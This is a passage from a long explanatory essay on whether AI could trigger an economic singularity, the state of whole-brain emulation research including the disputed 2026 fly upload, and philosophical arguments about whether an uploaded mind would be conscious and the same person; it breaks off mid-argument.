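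In an economy where the elasticity stays below 1, computing can become almost free and hardly matter, because labour takes nearly all the spending and sets the pace. Above 1, spending moves towards the input that is improving fastest. Once information capital, such as computers and software, does nearly all the work, Nordhaus's growth rate is approximately

g = h + s(Y/K)

Here h is the annual rate at which information capital improves, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and Y/K is output per unit of capital. Since Y/K grows at the rate h, g rises every year. The economy keeps using information capital to make more and better information capital.

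Output remains finite at every date, so this is not a finite-time singularity. Nordhaus instead counts annual growth above 20% as a singularity. In his simulation, labour is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth stays unremarkable for decades, then accelerates sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, although labour's share of income falls towards zero.

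Consumer substitution could also raise growth if people spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929 and found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. He then tested for substitution in production.

| What he measured | What an approaching singularity would show | Result in the 2017 version |
|---|---|---|
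| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative, about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Weakly positive, up almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital compared with output | Rising faster and faster | Negative, slowly falling |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Weakly positive |
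| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss improvements in computing | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Nordhaus extended the recent trend and estimated that the United States would reach that share around 2100. The other positive test gave a later date. Both estimates assume a steady trend. If the theory is right, change will accelerate, so both dates are probably too late.

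The tests also cover only one route to a singularity. In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson notes that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. An intelligence explosion would change that rate, and it could start inside a few companies before it altered capital's share of national income. A participant in the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* adds that Nordhaus uses fairly little data, from a short period, and makes strong assumptions about how technology changes the economy.

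Nordhaus published the final version of the paper in 2021, before chatbots became popular. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of his indicators and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because machines that ran the economy might eventually produce more from each unit of capital, which would lower the ratio. Nordhaus's negative result on that ratio is therefore weaker evidence against a singularity than it seemed.

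For each of twelve indicators, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab simulates what might have happened if the trend had stayed flat after 2010. A recent value above 80% of the simulated ones counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The previous edition had rated seven neutral, and the change came from interest rates. The lab found "no decisive evidence" in either edition.

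Six of the twelve indicators passed the 80% line. Chance alone would produce two or three, so the result is suggestive, but several of the six measure related things. The two with strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have also been rising since before modern AI. The lab deliberately counts such persistence as evidence. The indicators for growth in output and in both measures of productivity, which a singularity would have to change, remained neutral.

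### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should expect this gap between impressive machines and unremarkable growth. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate processes. Adoption is the slowest, because organisations have to change how they work, and in fields such as medicine someone has to show that a system is safe.

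Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Better motors alone could not have brought those gains much sooner.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, summarises Narayanan and Kapoor's view as one in which AI has profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones. This understates the effects they allow for, since they also count electricity as a normal technology. They accept that AI could transform society but deny that it will do so too fast for people to respond.

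A good reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can do some of the work of adoption. Firms often keep old software because rewriting it is slow and risky. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A system that can do this could also adapt itself to a company's records or train the staff who will use it.

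Falling prices should help as well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years, so firms could afford to experiment. They warn that more advanced systems may need much more computing, which would offset some of the saving.

Established firms might not have to change if new ones outgrow them. In his exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. When it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. But he doubts that this would produce a very sudden takeoff, because the automated part would still depend on the rest of the economy.

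These replies work best for software and office work. AI can write a hospital's application to use a new diagnostic system, but it can't approve the application or make patients recover sooner to shorten a trial. Axios adds that workers have to decide when to trust systems whose abilities are changing faster than anyone can evaluate them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger where adoption depends on permission or physical experience than where a firm can quickly try a system and discard it.

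### The marks in 2026

AI capabilities have improved quickly and, on one broad measure, steadily. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A steady rise in scores from a tenfold annual increase in computing power does not clearly show acceleration, though a point on the index does not represent a fixed amount of capability.

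METR's time horizon, measured in hours of skilled human work, can no longer show whether progress is accelerating. In 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tests contain too few long tasks. The tests would give similar results for a model with a horizon of two days and one with a horizon of a week.

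Much of the new capability does not reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The likely reason, as in AI research, is that people still do much of the other work. For now, the result supports the view that AI is a normal technology.

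According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*, the use of generative AI at work fell in one recent survey but kept rising towards 50% of workers in two others. US firms lead in adoption but expect little change in their use, whereas firms in Britain, Germany and Australia expect to use more.

Productivity growth is the most encouraging figure for people who believe in a takeoff. US output per hour rose by 2.9% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from the asset manager GSFM. The note attributes the rise mostly to spending on AI data centres, which raises output but needs few workers, and to a near halt in hiring. Together these raised output per hour even if most people worked as before.

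The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. Fortune (2026) reports that he saw a productivity take-off in revised figures showing that the United States added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024, while the economy kept growing. But Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity, inflation or the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms.

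The history of computers somewhat supports the doubters. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares today with 1987 to 1995, when office computers were common but productivity had not yet boomed. Output then grew by about 3% a year and working hours were rising. Hours are now falling, which CSIS considers more like 2009, when employers cut staff in a recession. Technology that replaces workers should also reduce hours when it succeeds, so the comparison is not decisive. But such technology should eventually speed up output growth too, and Stanford's tracker still shows output growing at around its historical average.

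Official statistics may miss some of the change because they tend to undercount free or much better services. In an interview with Khanna (2026), *Now you see it, now you don't*, the economist Michael Spence says the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in these statistics. But Nordhaus designed his test of productivity outside information technology for this problem. If AI makes drug companies or builders much more productive, the gains should appear in their output even when nobody measures the AI correctly.

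### Readings that would count

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives forecasts for 2030 that readers can check. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That growth rate would double output in five years, but it is still below Nordhaus's threshold of 20% and Open Philanthropy's threshold of 30% for explosive growth.

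A better sign of a singularity than one fast year would be growth in a leading economy that rose above 5% and then increased in each of the next several years, while hours worked stayed flat or fell and productivity rose in industries that neither make nor sell computers. One fast year would mean little because economies often rebound after recessions, as many did in 2021. A few years of 4% growth followed by a slowdown would resemble the late 1990s. Growth that stayed near 2% or 3% until the mid-2030s, while AI capabilities and adoption kept rising, would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

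Low economic growth over the next year or two would not rule out an intelligence explosion inside AI companies. The most useful test for one is whether human labour still limits invention. An AI company could stop its staff from choosing research questions and checking results in one part of its work, and see whether progress there slowed. If several generations of models improved just as fast without that help, AI would differ from steam, electricity and the internet, which always needed people to improve them. If progress slowed each time people stepped back, AI would still be multiplying human work.

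## Whole-brain emulation: how it would work and how far it has come

If engineers could copy inventors, human labour would also stop limiting invention. Whole-brain emulation is the proposed way to do this. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford roadmap that the field still uses, describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Mind uploading depends on this technique and adds the hope that the person continues as the emulation.

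### What counts as an emulation

A simulation reproduces what a system does, by whatever means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior. Suppose a programmer wants to play an old console game on a modern computer. They could watch the game and write a lookalike, which would work until a player tried something the programmer hadn't seen. Or they could write an emulator, which imitates the console's processor and runs the original game, so that even the bugs reappear.

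Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, apply the distinction to a chatbot trained on someone's diary. The chatbot could copy the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the chatbot would probably make one up, while an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

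A brain-computer interface connects a living brain to a machine. The brain still does the thinking, so the interface is neither a simulation nor an emulation. If the patient dies, the computer has some recordings of neurons but nothing that can think. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, implanted chips like Neuralink's usually record up to about 1,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons at a time.

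Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of behaviour one would expect from the original. It doesn't have to repeat everything the original would have done, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, making tiny differences between two runs grow. They also distinguish a generic human emulation, which can do and learn whatever people typically can, from the individual emulation that uploading would require, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills.

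### How much detail is enough

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. From level 4 downwards, each level includes everything in the one above it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information processing in the abstract, as in early AI programs |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Neurons that fire, and changing synapses (the junctions where they pass on signals) |
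| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in parts of each cell |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
| 8 | The states of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell |
| 10 | Individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Models lower in the table need less theory about how the brain works and rely on better-understood physics, but they need far more data and computing power.

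Nobody knows which level of detail is enough, because that depends on whether the smaller-scale details average out. Electric currents in a computer vary slightly, but each bit is still a 0 or a 1, so an emulator can ignore the currents. A model of a turbulent fluid, however, gets the large eddies wrong if it leaves out the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say a system has scale separation when its small-scale details average out, and they accept that brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has none. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions, so small disturbances in a brain can sometimes have large effects.

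In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most of the invited experts chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought a less detailed model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. These were educated guesses, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the required level of detail as unresolved. The practical way to find out is to build models of small animals at several levels and see which ones fail.

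The roadmap also assumes that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, much as someone can copy a page in a language they can't read if they can tell the letters from the stains. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that researchers would still need to understand the tissue well enough to recognise which of its features matter.

### From tissue to a running model

Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers have to record its activity while the animal is alive. They then fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The images have to be sharp enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres wide. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a mouse brain would fill about a million terabytes, and those of a human brain more than 2,000 times as much.

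Next, software traces each fibre through thousands of slices to produce a connectome, the map of neurons and their connections. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. Schons says this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. The first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years of proofreading, according to the neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

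The map shows which neurons touch and how often, but the model also needs a rule for how each neuron responds. In the most common simple rule, a neuron adds up incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Ideally, researchers would set the thresholds and other values from recordings of the same animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine one animal's wiring and activity exceptionally rare.

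Running the model is a smaller problem than collecting the data for it. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20 of the graphics processors used for AI, and a human brain about 20,000. The processors would spend most of their time moving data instead of calculating.

The model then needs a real or virtual body. Its outputs have to move the body, and the movement has to change the model's sensory input. Finally, researchers check the model against recordings they didn't use to build it. A harder test is to stimulate a neuron in a living animal and see whether the model predicts the response. The field has no agreed set of tests, so a company can announce success by its own standard.

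### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome doesn't give the exact strength of a synapse or the delay before a signal crosses it. The number of contacts between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other.

It also leaves out most chemical signalling. Neurons release substances that drift beyond the synapse and change how whole circuits behave, which is one reason a hungry fly reacts to sugar differently from one that has just eaten. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on the roundworm *C. elegans* in which researchers stimulated neurons directly and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that researchers would not have predicted from the wiring, because neurons also communicate outside the synapses. This is strong evidence that even a perfect wiring map is not enough to emulate a brain.

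The map also doesn't show how synapses change with experience, because it records the brain at a single moment. A model built only from the map can't learn. A human emulation with this defect might remember its childhood but form no new memories, even of how the current conversation began.

Recordings can supply some of what is missing in small transparent animals, but not in mammals, because light doesn't reach deep into the brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in a mouse, between 1% and 2% of its brain. For mice and people, scientists would therefore have to work out what each neuron does from its structure and molecules alone. Schons calls this approach speculative, and it is probably the weakest step in the plan.

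### Progress by animal

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models have reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | Crawling towards an attractive chemical |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 to 166,000 | Complete | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Imaged, tracing unfinished | Some eye control and responses to moving scenes |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Activity in small regions |
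| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, under a millionth of the brain | No behaviour, only tests of computing capacity |

Sceptics often cite the worm C. elegans. Scientists published its wiring in 1986, and the volunteer project OpenWorm has been trying to simulate the whole animal since 2011, yet nobody has produced a convincing digital worm. The best model so far, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons, a virtual body and simulated surroundings, and it reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. But its developers adjusted the synapses until the network matched recorded activity, so the model doesn't show that the wiring alone produces the crawl.

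Another group ignored the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation, like the diary chatbot.

Schons replies that the worm is harder to study than its size suggests. It twists so much that researchers have recorded only half of its neurons at once when it is held still, and less than a third when it crawls. That explains the shortage of data, and larger animals may be easier to record. But it doesn't address the finding about signals outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides, a large class of the chemicals that carry them.

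The most encouraging result comes from research on the fruit fly. In 2024, researchers published a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a working model that relied on very crude assumptions. Every neuron had the same threshold and timing, and they found by trial and error a single number to convert synapses into signal strength. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube.

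The researchers then tested the model's predictions by using light to activate the same neurons in live flies. Some were right and some were wrong, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Schons adds that most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and that the model couldn't fly, socialise or learn.

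It is still surprising that such a simple model worked at all, and it suggests that wiring accounts for much of a fly's basic reactions. This may not hold for people. Mineault points out that flies' brains are very similar to one another and their wiring largely determines what flies do, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex.

### The disputed fly upload

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats, next to an animation of its brain activity. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, says the claim drew millions of views and surprised neuroscientists.

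Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team, which includes Shiu, connected his 2024 brain model to an existing virtual body. The program passes information between brain and body every 15 milliseconds. When the body touches virtual sugar, the program activates taste neurons in the model.

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon used only a handful. The team chose by hand how strongly each one affects movement. The leg movements come from separate programs trained to imitate real flies, so the lifelike walk isn't evidence that the brain model works. The model has a visual system, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

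Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports Eon's claim that the system reproduced behaviour with 91% accuracy. The technical account doesn't give this figure, and it is hard to interpret without a list of the behaviours tested.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, wrote that he had told the company "NOT to declare that you 'uploaded a fly' unless you had damn good evidence". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes him and reports that other experts privately agreed. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asked how the model could control a body without anything like a spinal cord, and whether it showed the activity that real flies use to keep track of their direction.

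Eon's own description shows that the critics are right. A fly that can't learn and performs a few behaviours through hand-set controls falls well short of even a generic emulation. The work is useful for testing how a brain model and a body might fit together, which is how Eon now presents it.

In September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus released a newer connectome, of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. The *Male CNS Connectome* covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. This removes one of the obstacles, because future models could trace the brain's commands much further towards the muscles.

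Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games such as Doom and Super Mario 64. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, says these demonstrations confirm that the map is useful in the real world. Mineault disagrees after examining the code he could find. For example, the fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber was overtrained on one song and hardly uses what it sees. Other projects add a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, and that program may account for most of the performance. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* notes that the developer of the Doom project decided which cells would trigger which commands.

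### From fish to people

The zebrafish larva may be a better test than the fly, because it is a vertebrate and its brain is transparent. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva during behavioural tasks and then scanned the same animal's brain. With the wiring mapped, they could test directly how well structure predicts function. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expected the full connectome in 2026, but *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a September report, describes a larval connectome as still under construction.

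No one is close to emulating a whole mouse brain. The largest detailed map covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, and people have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of them. Models cover only parts of the brain, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of the human brain on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran 120 times slower than a real brain, so five minutes of simulated activity took about ten hours. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but MRI can't show individual neurons. The model also had a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a person has. The run tested computing capacity and provides almost no evidence about whether emulation works.

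### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. As Schons reports it, imaging would cost $200–300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. In January 2026, Schons claimed that about $100 million and five years would be enough, because of three advances:

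- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to as much as twenty times its normal size with a polymer like the one in nappies. Cheaper light microscopes can then show the synapses.
- Protein barcodes, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, give each neuron its own combination of colours, so software can more easily tell it from its neighbours.
- PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, has learned from thousands of corrected examples what real neurons look like. It rejects implausible connections and cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

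An 80-fold cut would reduce Wellcome's proofreading cost to about $90–260 million. With imaging at the old price, the total would be roughly $290–560 million, so reaching $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging or further automation. A total of $100 million is about $1.40 per neuron, whereas Schons says proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which seems the safer estimate.

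Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028, which should show whether the savings are real. The long-term fall in costs supports optimism. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron.

Using a simple extrapolation at current equipment prices, Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. That would pay only for mapping the wiring, not for the recordings and molecular data a working model also needs.

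### When a human emulation might arrive

The most optimistic forecast comes from the co-founder of Eon, a company that was raising money at the time. TBPN Digest's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026) reports that the co-founder expects people to be moving their minds to the cloud in five to ten years.

Schons, who also led the State of Brain Emulation Report, thinks a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could arrive in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He acknowledges that the costs could be ten times higher and that the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the end of the century. His budget for the human emulation is also lower than his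 own extrapolated cost for the wiring map, so it depends on prices continuing to fall.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human emulation is "likely a few decades away". The article is about the report Schons led, and one of the institute's scientists contributed to that report, so the article isn't independent support. The team has reason to be hopeful about its own field, but its emphasis on missing data makes its forecast more credible than Eon's.

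Earlier projects are a reason for caution. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with about €1 billion in funding over a decade and goals related to those of Blue Brain, an attempt to simulate a rodent's brain. According to the State of Brain Emulation Report's website, several of Blue Brain's original goals proved harder to reach than expected. More capable AI could speed up parts of the work, as it already has with proofreading. But Schons doubts that it would shorten the whole process much, because preparing tissue takes as long as the chemistry requires and many steps must happen in order.

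He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would have a human brain's general abilities but nobody's memories. Even his late-2040s date therefore isn't a forecast of uploading. Copying a particular person would require the missing information about synapses from that person's own brain.

Emulations of small animals are an early test of these forecasts. If nobody has built an emulation by the mid-2030s that learns like a fly or a fish, and behaves like one in situations its builders didn't prepare it for, the later dates should be pushed back too.

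### Copying, pausing and speeding up a mind

If a human emulation worked, its complete state could be saved as a file. Training a surgeon takes many years, but an emulated surgeon could be copied with all their skills. Sandberg and Bostrom think that copyable brains could have immense economic effects, and that backups could provide a kind of "digital immortality" for those who could afford them.

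An operator could also pause an emulation and restart it later from the same moment. Medical researchers could try two treatments on the same emulated brain, each from an identical starting point, which is impossible with a patient.

How fast an emulation would run is less certain. Andregg argues, according to Cuarto Poder, that digital minds could run much faster than biological ones because transistors are billions of times faster than neurons. But updating one model neuron takes many operations, and the results have to travel between processors, which is why the Fudan model ran so slowly. If better hardware let an emulation run at ten times human speed, it could do ten years of thinking in one year.

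Copies would also need hardware. Schons estimates that the simplest kind of human model would need 20,000 processors, so a million emulated engineers would need 20 billion. The first emulations would therefore be far too expensive to run in numbers large enough to set off a singularity, although cheaper computing could change that.

Two copies started from the same file would soon differ, because they would have different experiences and random noise would affect their neurons differently. After a year, both would remember the same childhood but a different year at work. This would happen whether or not either copy was conscious or was still the person whose brain the scan destroyed.

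## Whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and the same person

An emulation could pass every behavioural test without settling whether the person survives as the emulation. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks two separate questions. The first is whether the upload would be conscious, meaning that being the upload would feel like something, as tasting coffee does. The second is whether it would be the same person whose brain was scanned.

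Even if an uploaded mind is conscious, it doesn't follow that it is the same person as the original. Suppose Ruth has a twin who matches her molecule for molecule. The twin is as conscious as Ruth, but if someone kills Ruth, she is dead even though the twin is still alive. *Replication Ethics* (2017) likewise holds that even a conscious emulation of someone's brain need not be that person.

Asking the upload whether it is conscious and whether it is Ruth would not settle either question. A good emulation says what the original would have said, so it will answer yes to both, whether or not either answer is true.

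### What consciousness might depend on

Functionalists think that a state is conscious because of its causal role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injuries cause and that makes people pay attention and pull away. Neurons play these roles in humans, but silicon could play them too if engineers organised it in the right way. Chalmers thinks functionalist theories are closer to the truth than their rivals. He admits that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious, but he says the same is true of neurons, and he sees no difference in principle between the two.

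Biological theorists hold that consciousness needs a living brain, or at least something with the same causal powers. The philosopher John Searle supported this view in 1980 with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers satisfy the people outside, but he doesn't understand what any of the symbols mean. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese.

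Searle also considered a version closer to uploading, in which the man opens and shuts valves in a network of water pipes that copies a Chinese speaker's brain synapse by synapse. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. This is less obvious than he thought, because a brain can understand Chinese even though no single neuron in it does.

*Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) reports another of his arguments, that information depends on an observer while consciousness does not. For example, the voltages in a chip represent a neuron only because an engineer reads them that way, but a headache hurts whether or not anyone interprets it. This is a good objection to the idea that information alone makes a mind. It is a weaker objection to functionalism, because the voltages in an emulation also affect one another, and can move an artificial hand,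 without anyone interpreting them.

Supporters of integrated information theory reject digital uploads for a different reason. They identify consciousness with the degree to which the parts of a physical system affect one another as a single whole. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch consider a computer that simulates every synapse of the relevant parts of a human brain. They think the simulated brain would not be conscious because it is virtual, just as a simulated star would not bend space around the computer. The computer itself is physical, but each of its components connects to only a few others, so they suspect that it would form many tiny units with hardly any integration, rather than a single whole.

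Under this theory, consciousness does not require living tissue. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as people if its physical causal structure were similar enough to theirs. An upload might therefore be conscious on hardware built like a brain but not on an ordinary server.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) cites a well-known attack on integrated information theory, the "unfolding argument" of 2019. Any network with feedback loops has a counterpart without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. According to the theory, the network with loops can be conscious but its counterpart can't. Experimenters learn about experience from outputs, such as what people say, so their experiments can't show that the theory is right about this difference.

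People who doubt that an upload would be conscious often point out that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, while those who think it could be conscious point out that a simulated computer, as Chalmers notes, really is a computer. Wetness depends on the material and computing depends on how the parts are organised, so neither comparison helps unless we already know whether consciousness is more like wetness or computing.

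### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

The gradual-replacement argument addresses whether an uploaded mind would be conscious and the same person. In it, a tiny device attaches to one of Ruth's neurons, learns how the neuron responds to signals, and takes over its job. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so Ruth behaves as before, and the device moves on to the next neuron. At one neuron a second, replacing all 86 billion would take about 2,700 years, so a real procedure would need thousands of devices working at once.

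*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which opposes functionalism, presents the neuron-replacement argument as an induction. Replacing one neuron leaves Ruth's consciousness as it was, and so does each further replacement, so the final silicon brain is conscious too. In this form, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, because steps that each seem to make no difference can add up to a large change, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

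Chalmers has a better version, in which he asks what it would be like for consciousness to disappear along the way. If it disappeared suddenly, a single replacement would have to make the difference. Ruth might be fully conscious after 40 billion replacements and not conscious at all after one more, although that neuron was no different from the billions before it. Chalmers adds that engineers could replace the decisive neuron in ten smaller parts. Either her experience would then fade over several parts, or it would vanish when one tiny speck of matter was replaced, which is very hard to believe.

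If consciousness faded gradually, Ruth might be seeing in black and white halfway through. She would still sort red apples from green ones and say that colours looked as vivid as ever, because each device does exactly what the neuron it replaced did. Presumably she would believe it too. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person could be so wrong about her own experience, so he concludes that consciousness most probably remains throughout.

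One objection is that it may be impossible to build a device that does everything a neuron does, including the chemical signalling that wiring maps leave out. Chalmers assumes that perfect replacements are possible, but grants that no program could provide them if neurons do something computers can't calculate. His argument therefore doesn't apply to a cruder device that changes how Ruth behaves.

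Supporters of integrated information theory can also accept that experience fades. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) shows why this is awkward by making the patient a supporter of the theory. The theory implies that his experience is fading, yet he keeps insisting that he is conscious. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) treats this "radical dissociation" between experience and cognition as a problem for the theory.

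But the patient's insistence isn't evidence for either side, because the thought experiment guarantees it. Chalmers also needs the patient to believe what he says. If belief requires consciousness, the patient's beliefs might fade along with his experience and leave only the words, in which case he would not be mistaken about anything. A footnote in the 2018 paper mentions a reviewer who wanted more reasons to think that cognitive states stay fixed during the replacement, and the whole argument probably depends on whether they do.

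The silicon brain in the story also differs from the kind of upload most people imagine. Ruth's replacements could be physical chips in her skull or processes in a distant computer that exchanges radio signals with her body. Chalmers treats the two cases alike. According to integrated information theory, the chips might keep her conscious, but the distant computer would not. Her behaviour would be the same in both cases, so the reply again depends on whether she could be wrong about her own experience.

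The argument makes functionalism more plausible but doesn't refute competing theories. Chalmers also predicts that most people will accept partial uploads as conscious once their friends and relatives have had the procedure and behave normally. He is probably right, but an upload that behaved normally but had no experience would convince them just as well.

### Two arguments about identity

Suppose from here on that the upload is conscious. Whether it is Ruth may depend on how the laboratory makes it. In destructive uploading, the scan destroys her brain. In gradual uploading, devices replace her brain piece by piece while she goes on living. Non-destructive uploading would need a scan that left her brain unharmed.

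The non-destructive case leads to an argument that uploading is not survival:

1. In non-destructive uploading, the upload is not Ruth.
2. If the upload is not Ruth in non-destructive uploading, it is not Ruth in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, the upload is not Ruth.

The first premise is plausible because Ruth gets up after the scan and goes home to her husband. If the upload were Ruth too, the woman in the bath and the upload in a computer would be the same person. The second premise is plausible because the upload is the same whether or not the scan kills the woman, and it is hard to see how killing her could turn the upload into her.

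Gradual uploading leads to an argument for survival. Suppose the devices replace 1% of Ruth's brain each month for 100 months.

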